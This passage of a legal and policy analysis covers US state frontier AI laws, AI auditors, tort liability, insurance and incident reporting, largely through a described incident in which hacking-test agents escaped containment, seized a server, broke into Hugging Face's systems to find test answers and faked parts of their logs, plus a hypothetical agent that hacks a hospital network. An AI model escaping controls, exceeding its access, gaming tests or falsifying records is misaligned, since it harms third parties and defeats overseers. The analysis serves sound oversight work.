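California's statute already contained versions of the internal whistleblower channels and the ban on local AI rules that Davis Wright Tremaine lists among the Illinois law's distinctive features. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is more original in amending the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The clause does not name a recipient for the disclosure, so a court could read it to protect someone who goes to a journalist. Illinois left out California's rule on the burden of proof.

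New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. The state's general labor law fills much of the gap by protecting workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it does not require an AI company to set up an anonymous reporting channel or keep its directors informed.

### Private auditors in Illinois and California

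Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on company premises.

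The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks, release reports and statements about risk. The report must also explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The act does not require the company to give state officials the full report. As with the White House accord, the auditor checks the company largely against the company's own rules.

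The Illinois law requires auditors to have competence and technical experience but does not create a license for them. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation, but neither bill requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations". According to a press release from the California State Senate, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, regards it as carrying out one of the main recommendations of the expert panel that Newsom had convened on frontier AI. The statute's text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designation. The system is then meant to work as follows:

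1. An auditor applies to the agency, describing its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
2. The agency considers whether the auditor can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it would assess.
3. A developer that wants an assessment chooses a designated auditor and pays it a market rate, which cannot depend on the findings.
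4. The auditor reports to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance.
5. The agency can suspend or end the designation under procedures that take account of false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other failures.

Developers do not have to take part in the system, and their reasons for doing so would come from customers, insurers and courts. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but does not settle the case.

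The companion law, AB 1405, is closer to an ordinary licensing rule. It requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. They must meet independence standards, which include not seeking a job with a company while auditing it, and they may not retaliate against their own whistleblowers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer a case to the attorney general. State-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements.

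A developer that chooses and pays its auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The ban on result-based fees does not fully solve this, because an auditor also wants to be hired again next year. The threat of losing a designation or registration helps, as long as the state checks the quality of audits and does not just collect reports.

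Illinois audits begin on the same day as the deadline for California to publish its criteria, and California's registry may open a year later. Firms that no state has vetted will therefore probably do the first Illinois audits. A California designation would have no legal force in Illinois, but a developer could use it as evidence that its auditor was competent.

### One new model in three states

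Suppose a San Francisco company has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It had $2 billion in revenue in 2026, has an office in New York, and plans to release the model nationwide on March 15, 2027.

In California, the company must:

1. Check that its published framework still fits the new model, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
2. Carry out the tests and apply the safeguards that the framework promises.
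3. Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of the model.
4. Publish the transparency report by March 15.
5. After that, report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

New York adds a step at the beginning. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The company must:

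1. File the statement, which names its owners, offices and contacts, and pay its share of the new office's costs.
2. Publish a framework that covers the ten subjects in detail. Its California document will do if it is specific enough.
3. Send the office its summaries on internal use, every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule.
4. Publish the same transparency report by March 15.
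5. Report any critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

In Illinois, the company must:

1. File a separate disclosure statement, pay another fee, and renew the statement every year.
2. Publish the transparency report by March 15, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form.
3. Send summaries of any internal-use assessments, and report incidents within 72 hours to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
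4. From January 1, 2028, keep a framework that meets Illinois law and hire an auditor each year.

The Illinois act sets no separate start date for release reports, internal-use summaries or incident reports. Illinois laws that do not set an effective date generally take effect on the following January 1, so a careful company would treat these duties as binding from the start of 2027.

Suppose the company's tests in February show that the model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. The company must summarize that result in its report but could redact details for public safety. Whether it has to delay the release depends on its own framework. If the framework rules out the release and the company goes ahead anyway, California and New York could each seek up to $1 million for that violation, which is less than five hours of the company's revenue at $2 billion a year.

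### Compliance and enforcement so far

Only California's duties are in force as of early December 2026. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that describes how it assesses risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation that a company had violated SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the framework required those safeguards only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute shows why clear drafting matters under SB 53, since the company that wrote an ambiguous framework is the first to interpret it.

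SB 53's reporting duty fits the Hugging Face attack, over which California is suing OpenAI, poorly. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of a disaster as large as the law's definition requires. The only other category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so the company could dispute whether the exception for such tests applied.

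An attorney general would have a better argument that the company broke its duty to follow its published framework, which must explain how the company manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. But the framework covers only catastrophic risk, and a break-in at one company may fall well short of catastrophic. A legislature that wants to learn of such break-ins should require developers to report any unauthorized entry into someone else's system, whether or not anyone is hurt.

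Legislators in Massachusetts and Utah have also proposed frontier safety laws, but neither state had enacted one by July, when Illinois became the third state to do so. Utah's bill, H.B. 286, would have required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk and for protecting children. The White House told Utah lawmakers in February 2026 that it opposed the bill.

### Approval and shutdown

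None of the three laws requires a state to approve a model before release, and none lets an agency suspend or recall one. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership and contacts, but neither law requires the agency to judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. New York's office can write rules that add reporting or publication requirements, but the act does not mention a power to license models.

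The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No other rule in the three statutes would have made it illegal to release a model because it was too dangerous. The amendment of March 2026 removed the prohibition, along with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It gave Governor Hochul a law that matches California's and is easier for companies to follow.

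An attorney general might still be able to stop a release under older laws. California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to halt an unlawful business practice, and New York's attorney general can seek a court order against repeated or persistent illegality in business. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing remedies in place. If a company were about to release a model in breach of its own framework, state lawyers could argue that the release was unlawful and ask a judge to block it. But they would first have to learn of the breach, and the company may not publish its report until the day of the release.

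## Liability after harm has happened

The penalties in the state frontier AI laws go to the state, not to the people a model has hurt. To get compensation from a developer, victims have to sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on injuries that people and companies cause one another. The main claims are negligence, product liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, all of which judges developed long before AI agents existed.

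### Negligence

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind courts compensate.

Courts often decide whether there was a duty by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, and a developer may argue that nobody could have predicted how its agent would cause the harm. LawAI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues in response that agents are opaque largely because developers prefer accuracy and efficiency to predictability. It proposes that courts recognize a duty in clear categories of personal injury cases and leave the detailed inquiry to the questions of carelessness and causation. This division is sensible because a careful developer could still avoid liability.

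Carelessness is harder to prove. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in their work, so if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained him. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who also works with LawAI, points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule does not cover AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons. He thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, but he doubts that this was clearly unreasonable, since testing a less restricted model has benefits.

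A plaintiff might have a stronger case by challenging the containment, because engineers have long known how to isolate a computer, while nobody can yet verify that a model will behave safely. OpenAI could reply that its agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. A developer's published safety framework could also help a plaintiff, because a jury may treat a failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness.

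Causation is the main obstacle when a criminal uses the model. According to DT Next's *Product liability*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the attack. A company is generally liable for a stranger's crime only if the crime was a foreseeable result of its own carelessness. In 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks sue airlines and Boeing on that basis. A developer that tests its models for help with weapons can hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. But the plaintiff must also show that the attack would not have happened without the model's help, which is difficult if the same advice was available in a library.

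When several AI agents work together, it can also be hard to tell which company's software caused the damage. Srinivasan (2026) wants policymakers to require systems for tracing agents' actions before courts have to improvise.

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316). Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes that the statute leaves other defenses in place, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can therefore make much the same argument by saying that it could not have foreseen what the agent did.

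Many victims of a cyberattack face another barrier, the economic loss rule. Courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial losses unless the plaintiff also suffered physical injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled against them because the leak had not damaged their property.

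### Product liability

In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that the defendant sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the product's manufacture, its design or its warnings. For a frontier model, the dispute will usually be about design. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that an influential 1998 legal guide, the Third Restatement, recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent. In California, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which helps plaintiffs a great deal when the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

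Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and one federal trial judge in Florida let her product liability claims go forward in an early ruling. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, although two readers who relied on it were poisoned and needed liver transplants. A developer would compare its chatbot's laboratory advice to that book. The comparison is much weaker for an agent that operates computers, and *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume.

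Product liability is little help against a model that the developer never sold. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing internally.

### Strict liability

Someone who keeps a tiger or blasts with dynamite must pay for any injuries that result, even if he took every reasonable precaution. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same class. Under the usual test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Millions of people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the argument is stronger against a developer than against a user.

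Courts have kept this category small. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the shipment of a toxic chemical by rail, reasoning that careful handling could have prevented the spill. A developer would argue that care could also have prevented an AI agent's escape, while a victim would reply that developers do not know how to make their models reliably safe. No American court has yet decided whether the category covers frontier AI. Legislatures can act sooner. DT Next cites law professor Bryan Choi's example of early lawmakers who imposed strict liability on aviation.

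Weil also considers a more modest change, in which the law would treat an AI system as owing duties of its own and hold the company liable for it as an employer is for an employee. In his example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face incident under this rule because its agents were pursuing the test score it had set as their goal. But the rule would not cover an agent that pursued a goal of its own, which is perhaps the most frightening case. Strict liability would cover that case if the harm was physical.

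In October 2026, LawAI published a commentary titled *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short.* The Hugging Face case supports its claim about current law. OpenAI admitted what its agents did and had the money to pay, but Hugging Face would still have struggled to prove fault.

### Lawsuits when the victim does not sue

Hugging Face indicated it would not sue OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia then announced a deal to buy Hugging Face. On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI. According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST does not believe it has been hacked and wants an injunction rather than damages.

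According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" caused access to Hugging Face's computers without permission. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to rule out the defense that the agents acted alone, but ruling out that defense would not prove what OpenAI knew. LASST also sued under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. It could argue that it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff time to the problem, a theory the California Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

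Consumer protection law gives state officials an easier route. On June 1 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state can build its case on what the company told customers, without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. It has since asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

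### A $2 billion hospital shutdown

Suppose a San Francisco company sells an AI agent to a medical billing firm in Ohio. The firm tells the agent to collect missing records from an Ohio hospital chain. When a login screen blocks it, the agent exploits a software flaw, corrupts the chain's data and disables its network for three weeks. The losses come to $2 billion.

| Who sues | Loss | Best claim against the developer | Main obstacle |
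|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chain, for repairs and ruined data | $300 million | Negligence or product liability | Courts disagree about whether data count as property |
| Hospital chain, for lost revenue | $1.1 billion | Negligence | The economic loss rule, unless the chain also proves property damage |
| Patients and their families | $200 million | Negligence or product liability | Proving that the shutdown caused each death or injury |
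| Doctors' practices and suppliers that lost business | $400 million | Negligence | The economic loss rule, which probably defeats them |

The hospital chain would probably do best to sue in California, where the developer is headquartered and cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense. Ohio's product liability statute defines a product as tangible personal property, which fits software poorly. A California judge might still decide that Ohio law governs part of the case.

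The chain would also sue the billing firm for giving the agent too much freedom. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a leading provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term might let the developer recover money from the billing firm, but the hospital chain never agreed to it. Under California law, each defendant at fault can owe all of a plaintiff's economic loss, so the chain could collect all of it from the developer even if the jury mostly blamed the billing firm. If the chain had ignored a warning to fix the flaw, the jury would reduce its award.

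Suppose the court rejects the $400 million in claims from other businesses and awards the remaining $1.6 billion. A developer the size of Anthropic could probably pay. A smaller one might have $300 million of insurance and $700 million in assets, but owe $400 million to lenders with a claim on those assets.

The smaller company would file for bankruptcy, which stops the victims from collecting while a court decides who gets what. The secured lenders are paid first, leaving $300 million in assets and $300 million in insurance. Even if there are no other creditors or legal fees, the victims get $600 million, or about 38 cents on the dollar. The shareholders lose their investment but owe nothing more. The hospitals, the patients and their own insurers bear the remaining $1 billion unless taxpayers cover it.

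### Rare and enormous harms

Liability can govern AI without a new agency or license, and usually without an act of Congress, because state courts already apply it. *AI Governance Under Political Constraints*, which LawAI published in September 2026, argues for liability after the fact. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, writes that tort law will largely govern frontier AI until legislators regulate it more heavily, and offers a qualified defense of negligence. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to test a model before release, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out.

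Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. It would refuse, on financial grounds alone, to pay $100 million a year for a precaution that eliminated the risk. A lawsuit is also useless if the disaster destroys the courts or kills the people who would have sued.

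In a LawAI commentary, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened. A developer would then pay for the extreme risk while it still had money. He concedes that such risks are very difficult to estimate, but argues that every other policy to reduce them also depends on an estimate. The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. After an accident that caused $1 million in harm, a court would therefore have little room to add damages for a trillion-dollar risk.

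Even perfectly enforced liability would leave some problems unsolved. Weil (2024) says in *The limits of liability* that liability is a poor tool for providing public goods. Safety research is an example, because a company that pays for it cannot capture the benefit to everyone else.

### Mandatory insurance

None of the three state frontier AI laws requires a developer to carry insurance. A requirement would make more money available to compensate victims, and an insurer could charge risky developers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. But insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes.

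*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that a badly designed insurance mandate would do little good. Trout favors a narrow mandate for catastrophic harm that encourages a few leading developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns and uses only for its own risks, because the money would stay within the same corporate group. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. His design is attractive because developers that shared one another's losses would have a reason to object when one of them skimped on safety.

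*Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at an October 2026 panel discussed nuclear power as a model for AI liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires operators of large reactors to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if damages from an accident exceed that insurance. Together these provide about $16 billion. In return, Congress capped the industry's liability. A similar system for AI would pay victims more reliably than a bankrupt start-up could, but if the cap were low, developers would again not bear the full cost of their risks.

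Insurance also depends on liability, because a company that expects to win every lawsuit has little reason to buy it. In *Liability and Insurance Comments*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warned California's expert panel that insurance alone would not make companies bear the costs they impose.

### How Congress could keep or erase these claims

State tort law stays in force unless Congress displaces it, and Congress has done so to protect an industry from liability for its customers' crimes. A 2005 federal law bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over criminal misuse of their products, with some exceptions. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it to reject Mexico's suit against American gun makers. A similar law for AI could block most lawsuits against developers over users who build weapons or hack hospitals. It would not necessarily protect a developer whose AI agent hacked a system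 without being told to, because no customer would have committed the crime.

A preemption statute can also have this effect through less obvious wording. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* examines the phrase "generally applicable," which drafters use in savings clauses to describe the state laws they mean to spare. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, but California's ban on the autonomy defense probably would not, because it applies only to AI. The savings clauses in pending bills will therefore matter as much as their safety rules.

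Kevin Frazier has argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that a federal moratorium would replace accountability with a regulatory vacuum. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says it wants lawmakers to focus on harmful use rather than AI development. That approach makes sense when the user is solvent and within reach of the courts, but it leaves victims uncompensated when the user is a hacker abroad.

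Some bills in the current Congress would expand liability for harm from AI, and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack someone. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. It would not protect developers that behaved recklessly.

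In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House made the proposal closest to the gun law. It urged Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress used the word "penalize", judges would have to decide whether it covered only fines or also damages a jury awards to a victim.

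## From incident report to emergency response

A lawsuit over an AI incident can take years, but officials have only hours or days to act if an AI system is still doing damage. Somebody has to tell them about the incident, and they have to learn what happened, then stop the system and help its victims recover. Federal and state law give officials different powers at each stage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test so far of those powers, because OpenAI and outside researchers have published detailed accounts of it.

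### The break-in, day by day

OpenAI ran its hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so that the results would show the models' full ability. Once the agents got out, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives these dates:

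| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team notices agents in training reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
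| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
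| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and the company concedes that some could have prompted a faster response. The decision to resume testing on July 7 looks especially bad in hindsight. OpenAI had no clear legal duty at that point to tell any official what its agents had done, so nobody outside the company could question the decision.

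Besides the containment failures at Anthropic and Meta, incidents involving OpenAI's agents also came to light. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied the agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed unexpected interactions between its agents and websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. Most of these incidents became public because the companies chose to disclose them, so it is hard to know how many others there were.

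### Who has to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). O'Melveny notes that the term covers loss of control, catastrophic harm, and theft or alteration of a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was right about the categories that require injury or catastrophe. The category for models that deceive their developer is more debatable, because the outside researchers found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Cal OES could have argued that the exception for tests designed to provoke deception did not apply, since OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. But the agency would still have needed to show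 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The federal law differs from the three state laws mainly in who has to report.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Federal (CIRCIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Critical infrastructure company that suffers the attack |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom |
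| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | CISA |
| In force in early December 2026 | Yes | No, from January 1, 2027 | Probably from January 1, 2027 | No, awaiting a final rule |

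California and Illinois send incident reports to the agencies that coordinate their disaster response, which already know how to reach hospitals, police and utilities. But New York sends them to a regulator of banks and insurers, which will have to pass an urgent report to someone else.

Even if SB 53 had covered the break-in, the state might have learned little from the report. A report needs only basic facts, such as the date, the nature of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the 15 days had run from July 20, OpenAI could also have waited until August 4 to file a report, two weeks after it told the public. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must also publish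 an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so Hugging Face could have reported OpenAI, but only once it knew whose agents had attacked it.

### The federal reporting rule is not final

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its latest target for finishing it, September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, and the rule was still there on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

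The rule is likely to cover most companies above small-business size in 16 sectors, including energy, health care, finance and information technology. In 2024 CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. An incident has to be substantial to require a report, for example by seriously disrupting operations or compromising confidential data. A company that has already reported to another federal agency may not need to file again if that agency has an agreement with CISA.

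CIRCIA puts the reporting duty on the victim, so it would not require a developer to report an attack by its own agents on someone else. But in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was also a victim. On July 5 its staff found that agents had taken over one of its servers. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence when the companies compared notes on July 20. If both had been reporting to CISA, an analyst might have noticed the match sooner. That depends on the final rule covering both companies, and on OpenAI accepting that agents it had launched could act "without lawful authority" on its own network.

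CIRCIA will also be easier to enforce than SB 53's reporting duty. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, it can ask for information. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena, and it can refer the matter to the Justice Department. The 2024 proposal would also have made companies keep relevant records for two years.

Other reporting laws would not have filled the gap in July. The SEC requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded. State data breach laws cover leaks of personal information, and a serious break-in may not expose any.

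### Fixing California's trigger

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, which it lobbied against in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own as a reportable incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would have given developers 72 hours to report such an incident to the attorney general. New York's original RAISE Act used a similar definition before the legislature amended it.

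In October 2026 LawAI published a commentary called *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US law and policy, had set out the broader aims in August, when he called voluntary reports insufficient. According to LawAI, he wanted mandatory reporting with power to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and government response capabilities in place before the next major incident.

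Any amendment has to settle when the reporting duty begins. If it began when an agent entered another company's systems, OpenAI would have had to report on or soon after July 20, when the damage was done. If it began when an agent escaped containment, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, early enough for a warning to help. But agents often look for unintended ways to pass their tests, and requiring a report of every attempt would overwhelm Cal OES. A duty to report agents that gain internet access or control of a system against the developer's instructions would cover the May and July warnings without covering every failed attempt.

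A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a reasonable argument for a high reporting threshold, but a weak one for excluding cases where an AI system autonomously attacks another company.

### Who can demand the records

OpenAI arranged the most detailed independent review of the break-in by letting two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its agents' behavior. They published 91 pages on August 26. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, while Mission Local gives the period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods leave out the warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem.

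Their report therefore gives strong evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence of what the staff knew. A prosecutor would need evidence of the staff's knowledge to prove intent, and a victim would need it to prove carelessness. LawAI called in September for a better investigation of the incident, and the limits OpenAI set are a good reason for one.

Several federal bodies can demand records without the company's consent. The FBI can use grand jury subpoenas, or a search warrant if a judge finds probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime. It doesn't first have to settle whether the hacking statute covers an agent that nobody told to attack. The FTC can also compel documents through its industry-wide inquiry. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes that inquiry as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue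 AI agents. The Commerce Department could also have tried section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which was in force in July.

Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. A letter from a member has no legal force. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but enforcing it against a company that refuses usually takes a vote of the full House or Senate and then a prosecution or lawsuit.

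State attorneys general have comparable powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and had served a subpoena on OpenAI by October 1. The subpoena covers the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information. If it had refused, Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a separate 15-state group seeking information about the same attack.

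Bonta's subpoena arrived about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. That is quick for a law enforcement investigation but slow for an agency that needs to know whether other laboratories have the same weakness. Cal OES could not have moved faster, because SB 53 lets it receive reports but not subpoena a developer or inspect its computers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences will follow once a company files a report.

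The federal government once had a body that might have done better, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2022 to study major intrusions and publish its findings. In 2024 the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for the theft of American officials' email. It had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies' cooperation. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board could ask the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to pursue, but it would need a statute to compel answers.

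### Who can order a halt

OpenAI stopped the agents itself. It ended the hacking tests on July 20 and reported three days later that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On July 29, it found and shut down another version of the same family. If OpenAI needed nine days to find every version on computers it controlled, an outside agency would probably take longer.

No agency could have ordered the shutdown on its own authority. The FTC or a state attorney general could have asked a judge for a temporary restraining order, as they could before a dangerous release, but they would have had to show continuing danger. By the time the government could have known that OpenAI was involved, the company was already containing its agents, so a judge would have seen little reason to intervene. A court order would matter more if a developer denied the problem or refused to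 stop.

A different power applies when an agent operates from computers that the developer does not own. At Hugging Face, the agents stored material in an account belonging to a customer of another service. A judge can authorize the FBI to seize such an account, or to remotely remove malicious code from computers across the country. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had remotely removed malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese hackers had hijacked.

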